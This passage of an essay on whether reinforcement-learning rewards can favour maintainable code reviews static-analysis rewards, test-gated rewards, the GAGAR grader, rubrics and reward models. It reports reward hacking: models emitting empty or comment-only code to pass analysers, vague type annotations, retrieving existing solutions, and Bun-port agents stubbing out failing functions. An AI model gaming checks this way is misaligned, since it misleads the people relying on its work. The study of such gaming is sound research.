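That may be true, but tone is a poor measure of whether a reviewer noticed something. A reviewer who writes "We already have `parse_date`, please use that" has identified the problem in a neutral tone. Reviewers may also be less likely to get angry at a program than at a person. The study also doesn't relate the redundancy of each pull request to the comments on it. A more convincing test would check whether anyone mentioned the existing function in the most redundant pull requests, and whether the project merged them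 anyway.

A 2026 survey by New Relic, which sells software for monitoring running programs, also suggests that code that looks good at review can cause problems later. According to Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code*, technology leaders rated AI-generated code above their own engineers' code at review, but also reported more production incidents and more time spent on repairs. The survey is weak evidence about maintainability because most of the reported problems are failures in running software, and New Relic benefits if companies conclude that review isn't enough. Most teams also said they often release AI-generated code without checking every line, so the high ratings may be a poor measure of what careful reviewers can see.

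### Language models as reviewers

A language model that receives only the diff has the same problem as a human who reads only the diff. Access to the repository should help most with duplication, because a program can quickly search for a counterpart to every new function, which few human reviewers have time to do. The project could also compute a similarity score like Huang and colleagues' and show the closest existing function to the reviewer, whether human or model. But access alone isn't enough, since the agent that wrote the second parser also had access to the repository and didn't search it.

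Comparing several solutions to the same task can reveal some of the same information. If one solution calls `parse_date` and another contains a new parser, the first shows the judge that a suitable function exists. Suppose each attempt has a 20% chance of reusing the function, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of eight attempts does so is

$$1 - 0.8^8 \approx 0.83.$$

In the remaining 17% of cases, all eight solutions contain a copy, and comparing them reveals nothing about the original. A comparison also shows only which solution is better, not whether any is good enough to merge. Dong and colleagues' grader relies on such comparisons to rank the passing attempts at a task.

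Kadam cites research showing that answer length distorts model judges' scores, and warns that this matters when they rate readability. A judge with this bias might score a date parser with a long description and several needless checks higher than the original three lines. One way to test for the bias is to pad a solution with comments that add no information and see whether its score rises.

Model judges' ratings also conflict with static analysis. In Kadam's experiments, repeatedly revising code in response to an analyzer's warnings reduced their number, but a model judge rated the revised code lower, whichever model had written it. The lower ratings may reflect awkward code that the analyzer missed, or a bias toward familiar style. Measuring how hard the two versions are to change later would help decide between these explanations.

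No judge can tell from the code what the bank plans to do with its date format. A human maintainer may have heard about the plan in a meeting, but a model has that information only if someone has written it down where the model can read it. The maintainers who wrote FrontierCode's grading criteria supplied some of this knowledge in advance, for example by requiring every line of a warning to go through `LOG_WARNING()`, but each task took them more than 40 hours to prepare.

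## Can maintainability be added to the reward?

A reviewer judging one change can't be certain how it will affect later work, but the judgement can still be useful as a reward. Outcome rewards give every passing attempt the same score. A rough measure of maintainability could do better, provided that it favours maintainable code more often than not and that the model can't easily raise its score without improving the code.

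### Static analysis as a reward

Static analysis is a cheap signal to add, because a tool can check a program without anyone writing tests or reading the code. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, used it in a training method called REAL, which combines two scores. One is the share of unit tests that a program passes. The other comes from MyPy, a tool that checks Python code for missing or inconsistent type information, and is 1 if MyPy finds no issues and 0 if it finds any. The reward is a weighted average,

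$$r = \alpha\, r_{\text{quality}} + (1-\alpha)\, r_{\text{tests}},$$

and a program that won't run gets −1.

MyPy, as REAL uses it, would object to `parse_date` because the function doesn't declare what it takes and returns. A change to its first line fixes that:

```python
def parse_date(text: str) -> date:
```

Yao and colleagues trained three sizes of the model Qwen2.5-Coder on 2,038 programming problems and tested them on 519 others. They also trained versions on each score alone. The table gives results for the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) and the largest (7 billion).

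| Reward | Size | Passes tests | Passes MyPy | Passes both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.5B | 19.7% | 21.8% | 5.0% |
| Tests only | 0.5B | 25.0% | 17.3% | 7.5% |
| MyPy only | 0.5B | 4.4% | 99.8% | 4.4% |
| Both (REAL) | 0.5B | 30.6% | 95.6% | 29.1% |
| None (before training) | 7B | 59.0% | 15.8% | 10.8% |
| Tests only | 7B | 66.7% | 15.0% | 12.1% |
| MyPy only | 7B | 56.5% | 94.4% | 54.1% |
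| Both (REAL) | 7B | 66.7% | 92.3% | 62.0% |

For the 7B model, REAL raised the share of programs that passed both checks from 10.8% to 62.0%. Asking for maintainable code in the prompt raised it only to 16.0%. With the quality score added, the model still passed the tests as often as the version that learned from tests alone.

The improvement is large but narrow. Each problem is self-contained, and solutions average about 150 tokens, so there is no existing code to reuse or duplicate. MyPy would give the second date parser a perfect score if it had type annotations.

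These experiments also help show whether test-only rewards make code worse, because they compare the same model before and after training on tests alone. Maintainability, as measured by MyPy, changed little. The share of clean programs fell by 4.4 percentage points in the smallest model and 0.8 in the largest, and rose by 0.6 in the middle one. With 519 problems, chance could plausibly explain all three changes.

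The results were different for security, which Yao and colleagues tested with the same comparison on 85 tasks that involve querying a database. After training on tests alone, the share of the 7B model's programs that both worked and resisted a common attack fell from 58.8% to 3.5%, and it also fell steeply in the two smaller models. One possible reason is that the insecure way to build a query is often simpler and so passed the tests more often. A test-only reward can therefore damage a quality it doesn't measure, although these results don't show that it damages maintainability.

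### Why quality should count only after the tests pass

When Yao and colleagues rewarded quality alone in early runs on a security dataset, the model learned to produce empty code or nothing but comments, which gave the analyser no defects to find. The smallest model in the table had a similar problem when only MyPy counted. Nearly all its programs were clean, but they solved 4.4% of the problems, down from 19.7% before training. The 7B model lost only 2.5 percentage points.

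A weighted average reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If tests and MyPy have equal weight, an empty program that runs and passes MyPy scores 0.5, while an honest attempt that passes 60% of the tests but fails MyPy because of one missing annotation scores 0.3. A model that can't fully solve a task can therefore get a higher reward by submitting an empty program.

A *test gate* removes this incentive by counting quality only when all the tests pass. If $T$ is 1 for a full pass and 0 otherwise, $q$ is a quality score between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is its weight, the reward could be

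$$R = T\,(1 - \beta + \beta q).$$

With $\beta = 0.2$, clean code that passes the tests earns 1, the messiest code that passes earns 0.8, and code that fails earns 0 however tidy it is. For code generation, Masud and colleagues recommend filtering by tests first and applying other preferences only to code that works.

With a gated reward, the model can also learn from a task it always solves. If all eight attempts pass and half of them are clean, the mean reward is 0.9, so the clean attempts get an advantage of +0.1 and the others get −0.1. The original version of GRPO would divide these by the standard deviation, turning them into +1 and −1. A missing annotation would then affect the advantage as much on this task as failing does on another.

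The gate doesn't protect the quality score itself. Python has a type called `Any`, which accepts every value, so a model can write this:

```python
def read_invoice_date(text: Any) -> Any:
```

The function still works and passes MyPy under its usual settings, but the next developer learns nothing from the annotations. Kadam found the same weakness across the studies in his review, including fixes that passed an analyser's checks but did not satisfy reviewers.

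A gate also depends on the quality of its tests and the conditions in which they run. *The Verification Horizon* reports that the Qwen Team's agent retrieved an existing solution in 4.3% of training attempts. About 72% of those attempts passed, compared with 60% overall. A quality score could further increase the reward for this shortcut, because maintainers may have already polished the retrieved solution. The team added a monitor that reads the whole attempt and penalizes such behaviour. The share of benchmark tasks the model solved through suspected shortcuts then fell from 28.6% to 0.6%.

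### GAGAR: ranking the attempts that pass

In September 2026, Dong and colleagues at Xiaomi described GAGAR, which replaces the fixed analyser with a language model that compares all the attempts at a task. This grader is an agent that can open the repository, read each patch and the steps that led to it, and run its own checks. It then scores every passing attempt from 1 to 5 on five criteria.

| Criterion | Weight | Example of a fault |
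|---|---|---|
| Approach suitability | 0.30 | A workaround that treats the symptom |
| Implementation precision | 0.25 | Special cases scattered through the code |
| Minimality of changes | 0.20 | Redundant helpers, unrelated refactoring |
| Unintended side effects | 0.15 | New risks in core parts of the program |
| Codebase consistency | 0.10 | A new mechanism where one already exists |

Attempts fall into three tiers based on their scores and any serious problems. An attempt reaches the top tier if it scores at least 4 on every criterion and has no severe process problem or unresolved regression. An attempt with a major defect, such as an unrequested rewrite or a workaround aimed at particular tests, goes in the bottom tier. The rest go in the middle.

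Each attempt then gets a factor $f$. The best in the top tier gets 1 and others in that tier get 0.9. In the middle tier, factors run from 0.85 down to 0.4 according to rank. Every attempt in the bottom tier gets 0.2. If $\bar{R}$ is the group's pass rate and $\bar{f}$ is the average factor of the passing attempts, the new advantage of a passing attempt is

$$A_i^{*} = (1 - \bar{R})\,\frac{f_i}{\bar{f}}.$$

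Suppose four of eight attempts pass, with factors of 1, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.2. The average factor is 0.7375.

| Attempt | Factor | Advantage from tests alone | Advantage with GAGAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best in the top tier | 1 | +0.5 | +0.68 |
| Second in the top tier | 0.9 | +0.5 | +0.61 |
| Middle tier | 0.85 | +0.5 | +0.58 |
| Bottom tier | 0.2 | +0.5 | +0.14 |
| Each of the four failures | – | −0.5 | −0.5 |

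The positive advantages still add up to 2, apart from rounding. GAGAR moves credit from worse passes to better ones and leaves the failures unchanged.

Multiplying each advantage by its factor, with no further adjustment, would leave the positive advantages in this example totalling 1.475 against −2 for the failures. Training would then push away from failures harder than it pulled towards successes. When Dong and colleagues tried this, training became unstable. The average attempt grew from 47,100 tokens to 114,100 in 30 training steps, compared with growth from 46,500 to 69,900 under the full method. The pass rate on DeepSWE dropped to 48.8% at step 20 and had recovered only to 56.2% by step 28, when the full method scored 62.2%.

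Using the factors directly as rewards would make the group's mean reward 0.37. The passing solution in the bottom tier would then get an advantage of −0.17, so training would discourage it even though it works.

### How GAGAR would treat the second date parser

Reuse of existing code falls under codebase consistency, the criterion with the lowest weight. If a patch with a pasted parser scores 3 on that criterion and 5 on the rest, its weighted score is 4.8 out of 5. The tiers penalize the fault more than this score suggests, because a single 3 keeps the patch out of the top tier and limits its factor to 0.85. The grader might also penalize the copy as a redundant helper.

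Other criteria could discourage reuse, much as pass-to-pass tests can. If an author extends `parse_date` to accept dashes, the grader could treat the edit as a new risk in core code, unless it accounts for why the shared function had to change.

GAGAR also has the least effect on the tasks that the model solves most reliably. If 15 of 16 attempts pass, each passing attempt has an advantage of only 0.0625 to redistribute. If all 16 pass, there is nothing to redistribute, so the model learns no more than it would from a test-only reward.

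### Did GAGAR improve the code?

At training step 28, MiMo-V2.6-Flash passed 62.2% of DeepSWE tasks with GAGAR and 50.2% with test-only rewards. Much of this difference comes from a collapse in the test-only run, which had scored 58.5% at step 20, only 3.7 points below GAGAR's step-28 score. The test-only run's attempts had quickly grown longer and more of them hit the length limit. Dong and colleagues stopped the run at step 28.

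GAGAR may therefore have helped mainly by keeping attempts short. At step 28, attempts averaged 112 turns, compared with 132 in the test-only run. The grader assesses how an agent worked as well as what it wrote, so it may act partly as a length penalty. Comparing GAGAR with a run that used tests and an ordinary length penalty would help separate the effect of the grading from the effect of shorter attempts.

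Dong and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 score attempts at 30 DeepSWE tasks for quality, without telling it which method had produced each one. At the last checkpoint both runs shared, GAGAR averaged 4.03 out of 5 and the test-only run averaged 3.70. Among attempts that passed the tests, GAGAR's also won 69.8% of comparisons.

These results show that the model learned what the grader rewards. Claude Opus 5 wasn't the grader during this training, but it used the same five criteria and had been the grader in an early version of GAGAR. The test-only run had collapsed by the last shared checkpoint. That run had more failed attempts, which were included in the sample and may account for part of the gap in average scores. The clearest gains were in precision, minimality and side effects, not in codebase consistency, the criterion that covers reuse. The study didn't have another developer or agent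 extend either model's code, so it doesn't show whether GAGAR makes later maintenance easier.

Xiaomi has since used GAGAR in larger training runs for MiMo-V2.6-Flash and MiMo-V2.6-Pro, with the stated aim of producing maintainable code that is ready to merge. The published scores from those runs are test pass rates, and Dong and colleagues compare them only with the scores of other companies' models.

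### Rubrics written for one repository

GAGAR applies the same criteria to every task. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, instead have an agent explore the repository and write a checklist for each task. Its items cover the scope of the edits, the stated requirements, the integrity of the codebase and the expected behaviour. Each has a weight $w$ of 1, 2 or 3. A model then marks each item as met ($s = 1$) or not ($s = 0$), and the patch's score is

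$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

A checklist for the invoice import might look like this:

| Item | Weight | Calls `parse_date` | Pastes a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imports each invoice with the right date | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Leaves existing tests unchanged | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Uses `parse_date` from the bank import | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Changes only the files it needs to | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Score** | | **1.00** | **0.78** |

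Only an agent that has looked through the repository could write the third item. When the agent wrote its checklists from the task description alone, their usefulness for choosing patches fell by 4.0 points with one coding model and 1.4 with another.

Raghavendra and colleagues at Scale AI tested the method by using it to choose among 16 patches for each task in SWE-bench Verified. With patches from Qwen3-Coder, those chosen with the checklists passed the hidden tests 54.2% of the time, compared with 39.6% for patches chosen at random and 50.2% for patches chosen by a model without a checklist. This shows that the checklists help find correct patches, but the experiment didn't test maintainability.

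The cases where a patch passed the tests but scored below 0.7 are more relevant. GPT-5 reviewed the failed items in a sample of tasks and rated 54% of them as useful objections. Most of these pointed to a missed root cause or an unhandled case, so they concerned correctness more than structure. The other 46% were redundant, too prescriptive or in conflict with the task. The pasted parser scored 0.78, so it would not have counted among these cases.

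Used as a reward, these checklists would therefore give the model a lot of bad feedback along with the good. Merged patches written by human developers averaged only 0.82, partly because the checklists could be too specific about where an edit should go. The integrity items also forbid broad refactoring, so they could penalize moving `parse_date` into a shared file. Raghavendra and colleagues leave training with rubrics to future work and expect reward hacking to be one of the difficulties.

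### Reward models that learn from commits

A *reward model* scores code without using a checklist. It usually learns from pairs in which one version is better than the other, adjusting its scores until the better version tends to score higher.

In *Themis*, Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026) assembled more than 350,000 such pairs and trained models of up to 32 billion parameters on them. The pairs cover five criteria, one of which is readability and maintainability, and users can choose which criteria the model applies. Part of the data came from merged commits, assuming that a developer who rewrites code usually prefers the new version. They also tested more than 50 existing reward models and found them weak at judging anything beyond correctness.

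Commits provide many examples of what developers consider an improvement. But Paul and colleagues used commits that change a single file, so a model trained on them sees few cases where code in one file duplicates code in another. A commit also records what a developer preferred at the time, not how much work the new version saved later. If developers misjudged future changes, a model that predicts their preferences perfectly could reproduce those mistakes.

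### What happens when a model trains against a judge

A judge that ranks existing code well may do worse as a reward, because training pushes the model toward whatever raises the judge's score. The Qwen Team describes the difficulty as a trade-off among three properties of a signal: using few enough resources for training, reflecting what people want, and resisting gaming.

| Signal | Cheap enough | Reflects what people want | Resists gaming |
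|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | Yes | Only a thin part | Fairly well |
| Model judges | Yes | Yes | Poorly |
| Expert review | No | Yes | Yes |

For maintainability, the middle column is too generous to experts and model judges, since even experienced engineers have predicted later effort poorly.

The team saw this gaming when it trained models to build web pages. Judges that looked at source code and screenshots gave higher scores to longer code, and the models learned to write increasingly verbose styling and scripts. The team solved this with a judge that operates the finished page in a browser, clicking and filling in forms. Its scores depend on what the page does, so extra code no longer helped, and output length stayed stable.

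That solution doesn't apply directly to maintainability, because both versions of the invoice import currently behave identically in any browser or test. A judge could observe a difference in behaviour only by asking someone to change the program.

Feedback from users could reveal some maintenance problems, because users return to the same code. The Qwen Team analyzed more than 535,000 rounds of conversation between senior engineers at its company and a coding assistant. Of the engineers' replies after their opening requests, 20.0% were negative. But 77.7% of those negative replies were about execution errors or misunderstood requests, so at most about 4% of all replies were complaints about anything else, including code structure. An engineer who discovers a duplicate parser a year later is also unlikely to report it in the conversation that produced it.

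The team notes that a proper repair and a workaround that hides the symptom can both pass the tests, and suggests future work on rewards that distinguish between them.

### Do these methods beat picking the best of several attempts?

Many methods for improving code use more computation than a single attempt, so a fair test should compare them with another method that uses the same amount. One simple option is *best-of-n sampling*, in which the model writes several solutions, a program ranks them and the user keeps the top one.

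Kadam made this comparison in October 2026, using a ranking that gives weight to an analyser's findings. He tested 66 techniques for improving maintainability, efficiency or security on Gemma 4 31B, measuring each on the quality it mainly targeted. Only one beat best-of-n by more than the 95% margin of error, and chance alone would produce one or two such results. Another 22 did worse than best-of-n. But 51 techniques scored better than a single attempt, so a study without the best-of-n comparison could have reported most of them as successes.

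In a smaller set of experiments on four models, analyser feedback loops and training methods beat best-of-n, but only on the issue counts that their own analysers produced. REAL's rise to 92.3% on MyPy also calls for caution, because MyPy supplied both the reward and the evaluation. Such narrow evaluation is common. Only 70 of the 628 studies in Kadam's review measured any quality other than the one they were trying to improve.

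The comparison somewhat understates the value of training. Best-of-n with eight samples uses eight times as much compute on every task, whereas a model needs only one attempt once it has been trained. For a model that millions of people use, training that only matches best-of-n could still be worthwhile.

Kadam is also the review's only author. He used language models to help screen 6,942 records, though he says he checked every decision himself. His maintainability measures are analysers, complexity scores and model judges, so a technique that made later changes easier without affecting any of these would look like a failure.

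### Rewarding the success of later tasks

The most direct reward for maintainability would come from later work on the same code. After an agent finishes a change, a second agent would attempt further tasks on the result, and the first agent's reward would depend partly on how well they went. With $K$ later tasks, each with a success rate of $s_k$, the reward could be

$$R = T\left(1 - \beta + \frac{\beta}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k\right).$$

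This is the gated reward from before, with the average success rate in place of an analyser's score. Pan and colleagues already have most of the setup it needs, since their experiments run later tasks on both agent and human code. They use that setup to measure agents rather than train them.

The first obstacle is compute. Suppose an agent makes 16 attempts at a task and half of them pass. If each passing attempt gets two later tasks, with four tries at each, that adds 64 runs to the original 16, and training takes about five times as much compute.

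Even then, the signal would be noisy. In CodeThread, building on agent code instead of human code lowered the success rate by 5.5 points on average. Distinguishing a 50% success rate from a 44.5% one with reasonable confidence would take about 660 tries by the second agent on each version. Errors average out over thousands of tasks, so training doesn't need a reliable comparison for each one, but such a weak, noisy signal would make learning slow.

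It would also be hard to tell which of the first agent's decisions affected the later result. A later failure may come from the inherited code, from the second agent's mistakes or from bad luck. Using the same second agent and the same later tasks for every attempt in a group would remove some of this uncertainty, but a single reward would still cover every step of the first agent's attempt. *The Verification Horizon* lists this kind of credit assignment as an open problem for long tasks even when the reward arrives at the end of the task itself.

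The choice of later tasks matters most, because it determines what counts as good structure. The second date parser would lower the reward if the next task changed both formats, but might raise it if only the bank's format changed. The mix of tasks should therefore resemble that in real projects, and a project's own history is the obvious source. However, the instructions and tests would have to work with the agent's code as well as the developers'.

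Short task sequences may not show the effects of technical debt. In SWE-Maintain, working code written by agents did not clearly hurt results on the next two tasks, so a reward based on similar sequences would mostly repeat what the tests already measure. Longer sequences in larger programs would give technical debt more time to matter, but they would be more expensive to run. If the sequences were predictable, the agent could also learn to prepare for changes that most real programs never need. For example, if every training project eventually added new date formats, it could learn to write elaborate date parsers.

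To save compute, an agent's developers could run later tasks once on a large sample of finished changes, then train a reward model to predict the results. The model would learn from measured consequences instead of programmers' preferences, and could score new code without running anything. The agent could still learn to exploit the model's errors, so the developers would have to keep running some later tasks to check the model's predictions.

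In any of these designs, agents would probably do the later work, because people are too slow and expensive to take part in every training step. The reward would then favour code that agents can change easily, whether or not people can.

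## Does maintainability still matter if agents maintain the code?

If agents make all the changes, it may be enough to reward code that agents can change easily. Agents read and rewrite code easily, so a confusing file may hinder them less than it hinders a person. Better models can later repair problems that earlier ones left in the code. Clear names and short functions are standards for human readers, and human judgement poorly predicted later work in Yamashita and Counsell's study. In SWE-Maintain, agents did about as well on working code written by agents as on the developers' own code, which also fits this view.

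### The Bun port

The best-known example of agents quickly rewriting a large program is Bun, a toolkit for running and building JavaScript programs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner (2026), describes how he had agents translate its 535,496 lines of code into the programming language Rust in 11 days. He writes that until very recently, a project like his could not change languages.

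Bun's developers had written it in Zig, a language in which programmers release memory by hand, and their mistakes caused crashes and memory leaks. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year for the port and could have done little else meanwhile. Such estimates are often too low. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how a rewrite planned for nine months can take two years because colleagues keep adding features to the old version. Sumner's port cost about $165,000 at the list price of the model, a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5.

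He spent three hours working out with Claude how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust, then tried the method on three files. After that, up to 64 Claude sessions worked at once. One session wrote code, two looked for faults in it, and another applied the corrections. The agents then worked through about 16,000 compiler errors, followed by the failing tests.

The agents took shortcuts when left to themselves. When Sumner asked them to get the code to compile, they replaced functions that didn't compile with empty ones. They also wrote long comments to justify workarounds, until he told the reviewing sessions to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation.

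Sumner reports 19 known regressions, all since fixed, and says the new version fixes 128 bugs. Claude Code has run on it since June 2026, and Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files inside the Claude Code program. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells Claude, so he has an incentive to present the work favorably, but people outside the company can run the new version.

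### What Bun had that many projects lack

Above all, Bun had a test suite that makes more than a million checks on each major operating system, and Sumner says he skipped or deleted none of them. The tests are in TypeScript, so they worked on the Rust version without translation. The agents also had the old program as an exact description of what the new one should do, a strict compiler, and a supervisor who knew the code. An agent working on an accounting program with a few dozen tests has much less to check its work against.

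Even Bun's tests missed some shortcuts. The old version stored long filenames in blocks of 2,048. An agent used 64 as a placeholder, with a comment about replacing it in a later phase, but it stayed in the code. This lowered the limit from 8.4 million filenames to 270,272, and Bun crashed on real projects that reached it. The placeholder was technical debt in Cunningham's sense.

The port is also weak evidence that agents can repair poor structure, because Sumner mostly kept the existing structure. He wanted his team to be able to maintain the code, so he chose a translation that anyone who knew the Zig version would recognize, and planned to refactor it later. Some later passes removed duplicate code. But a faithful translation of the accounting program would still have two date parsers, and to repair that, a later model would need the information that the two should change together.

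### Do agents also do worse in poor code?

If structure mattered only to people, agents should do equally well in good and bad code. *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (Borg, Tornhill and colleagues, 2026) tested this using Code Health, the metric from *Code Red*. Borg and Tornhill both work at CodeScene, which sells Code Health.

The study used 5,000 Python programs from programming competitions, each 60 to 120 lines long and with at least one code smell. Half were healthy, with a score of at least 9 out of 10, and half were not. Five mid-sized models tried to refactor all 5,000 programs for maintainability. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried 1,000 of them, both directly and through Claude Code. The study then ran each refactored program's tests to see whether it still worked.

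| Model | Broke healthy code | Broke unhealthy code | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 19.3% | 27.8% | 31% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 35.9% | 47.0% | 24% |
| GLM-4 32B | 39.9% | 50.0% | 20% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.3% | 59.4% | 25% |
| Granite 4.0 Small | 53.5% | 62.8% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.2% | 16.0% | 17% (n.s.) |
| Claude Code | 3.8% | 5.2% | 27% (n.s.) |

The paper's 30% figure comes from the first row. Qwen broke healthy programs 8.6 percentage points less often than unhealthy ones, a relative reduction of about 30%. This is the largest of the five significant results, and it covers failed refactorings, not bugs in general or the time agents need.

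The difference for the two Anthropic systems could be real or due to chance. Claude Code broke only 19 healthy programs and 26 unhealthy ones, which is too few to tell. Either way, a gap of 1.4 points matters less in practice than one of 8.6, so better models may make poor structure less harmful. Claude Code's failure rate was also low because it mostly changed names and layout, which rarely breaks anything.

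A metric designed around human readers is therefore related to where models fail, which is a reason not to dismiss human standards altogether. But it is a weak guide to whether a model will break any one program. Even when Borg and colleagues combined it with program length and how predictable the text was to the model, they could separate broken refactorings from working ones only slightly better than by guessing. Poor code health may not be what causes the failures, either. A harder competition problem can need more branches, which lowers the score, and can also be harder to refactor correctly. The programs were also single files, so the results don't cover what happens when an agent overlooks a second date parser elsewhere in a codebase.

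Costs also rose from step to step in SlopCodeBench, though poor structure may not be the main reason. There is modest evidence that poor structure hinders agents, and it is weakest for the best models.

### Shore's model of upkeep

Agents might make each maintenance task quicker but also write far more code. James Shore, a longtime consultant to software companies, argues in *You Need AI That Reduces Maintenance Costs* that a team that writes code twice as fast needs code that takes half as much work to maintain. Otherwise, maintenance will take a growing share of the team's time. He assumes, for illustration rather than from measurements, that a month's worth of code needs 10 days of upkeep in its first year and 5 days in every later year.

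In his model, a team spends more than half its time on maintenance after 31 months. Halving upkeep delays that point to 68 months, and doubling it brings it forward to 10. He then has the team adopt AI in its third year and double its output. If upkeep per unit of code also doubles, new work falls back to the earlier level after 5 months. If upkeep per unit stays the same, the gain lasts 19 months. After about 40 months, the team does less new work each month than it would have done without AI.

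In that last result, the team with AI does less new work because it has more code to maintain, but its total output never falls behind that of the same team without AI. If the totals were ever equal, both would have the same amount of code to maintain, and the team with AI would pull ahead again. The drop in new work is a real loss if nobody needed the extra code.

Justin Duke, who runs the newsletter company Buttondown, thinks this often happens. In Applied Cartography's *Just aim the cannon correctly*, he accepts Shore's account of maintenance but not the pessimism about current tools. He writes that agents are very good at adding features and at telling people that a feature is a good idea, but he gets more value from having them shorten test runs, remove dependencies and diagnose faults. Shore allows that AI could make maintenance faster without making the code easier to maintain.

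### When is debt a sensible choice?

Shore's model has no end date for the code. Giving it one shows when a shortcut pays. Take a feature that needs 20 working days by hand. If AI writes it $s$ times as fast and its upkeep is $k$ times the normal amount $U$, the total number of days is

$$\text{total} = \frac{20}{s} + kU.$$

The table uses Shore's upkeep figures and doubles the writing speed in the last three columns.

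| Life of the code | By hand | AI, double upkeep | AI, same upkeep | AI, half upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 25 | 20 | 15 | 12.5 |
| 1 year | 30 | 30 | 20 | 15 |
| 3 years | 40 | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| 10 years | 75 | 120 | 65 | 37.5 |

Over ten years, upkeep takes 73% of the total time spent on hand-written code. For AI-written code that needs the same amount of upkeep, the share is 85%. It stays at 73% only if AI halves the upkeep, as Shore's rule requires. Even without that reduction, AI-written code takes less total time than hand-written code at every age.

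If the quick version needs twice as much upkeep, it is the better choice only if the code lives for less than a year. Teams often don't know how long it will live. If a prototype lasts either six months or three years, writing it quickly is better when the chance of scrapping it at six months is more than two in three.

If agents halve the work of maintaining any code, good or bad, more technical debt becomes worthwhile. The careful version then takes $20 + U/2$ days and the quick one $10 + U$, so the break-even life rises from one year to three. The quick version still takes more work overall if the code lasts longer than that, and a payroll system may run for decades.

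Better models could also make it sensible to delay a repair. If fixing a bad module takes eight hours today and will take four next year, waiting saves four hours of repair work. The team should wait only if the module will cause less than four hours of extra work in the meantime.

### Who pays?

These sums assume that whoever saves the time also does the upkeep. A contributor to an open-source project may leave once the maintainers merge the change. For that contributor, the comparison is 10 days against 20 no matter how long the code stays in use, so the quick version is always the better choice. For the same reason, Holmstrom and Milgrom's worker neglects a machine that someone else owns.

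*An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026) describes this as a tragedy of the commons, in which each person gains by using a shared resource but overuse harms everybody. Here the shared resources include reviewers' time and the codebase. The researchers analyzed 1,154 posts from Reddit and Hacker News. Developers complained of having to do the checking that the code's author had skipped, and one team reported 30 pull requests a day for six reviewers. Others wrote that AI made them faster but also made technical debt build up faster.

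The study can't show how common these experiences are. Baltes and colleagues searched for the exact phrase "ai slop", which mostly critics use, and left out one discussion because it was about using AI successfully. They acknowledge this bias and make no claim about developers in general. The posts also date from September 2025 or earlier.

The Linux Foundation's 2026 survey of 234 open-source contributors and maintainers didn't select for critics in this way. *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era* (Carter, 2026) reports that respondents estimated 25% of incoming pull requests were low-quality AI work, and 31% in projects with more than 50 contributors. In those larger projects, 64% of maintainers said AI-assisted contributions had made reviews longer. Help Net Security's *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (2026) adds that these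 maintainers now worry more about burnout than about code quality.

In the same survey, 66% of respondents said they put time saved by AI into reducing technical debt, slightly more than the 63% who put it into new features, according to ITmedia's *「PRの25％はゴミコードだが、生成AIはOSS参加の障壁を下げた」 疲弊するメンテナンス現場に生じた“摩擦”* (2026). All these figures are people's own estimates. They measure the burden of review better than the later burden of maintaining the code. Maintainers also can't always tell whether AI wrote a bad patch.

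Better models may not reduce the burden on reviewers. The curl project ended its bug bounty in January 2026 because made-up bug reports from AI were taking up too much time. By April, its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, said those reports had stopped. But *AI Slop and the Software Commons* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026) notes that in October he was receiving so many accurate reports, often hundreds of lines long, that they were a burden too.

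Baltes and colleagues propose that projects make contributors do more of the checking. Contributors would state what they had verified and how, and maintainers would send back changes that lacked this evidence. The researchers also want projects to track review effort, rework and defects found after merging. None of these proposals has been tested in a trial yet. Inside a company the problem should be smaller, since the firm that benefits from the speed also pays for the upkeep, but a manager who rewards merged pull requests can recreate the problem between colleagues.

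### Paying agents to refactor

A team could also use agents to reduce technical debt. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (Herbold, 2026) simulates mixed teams in which agents that write features and fix bugs add debt, neglected debt slows development, and a refactoring agent removes some of it. A search then finds the cheapest team for each of 432 scenarios.

In the simulation, bugs that reach users cost more than either developers or agents, and 61% of the agent budget goes to finding bugs. Teams with capable agents are usually cheaper than human-only teams, but teams with weaker agents aren't consistently cheaper. These results depend on assumed values for how capable agents are, how fast debt builds up and what a bug costs. The simulation can help a team see which assumptions matter, but it can't show that refactoring by agents is worth its cost, because one of its assumptions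 is that such refactoring removes debt.

It also assumes that nobody needs to supervise the refactoring agent. In the experiment by Borg and colleagues, Claude Code improved the Code Health score without breaking the tests in only 25% of unhealthy programs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 on its own did so in 69%, but it broke 16% of them. Most real programs have less thorough tests than those of a programming competition, so someone would have to check the result.

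That check may take more time than the refactoring. In the earlier estimate, the second date parser added an expected 12 minutes of later work and a shared one added 3, so removing the copy saves an expected 9 minutes. Even if an agent does the refactoring without using any developer time, a developer who spends 10 minutes reviewing the change loses more time than it saves. If good tests cut the review to 2 minutes, the change is worth making.
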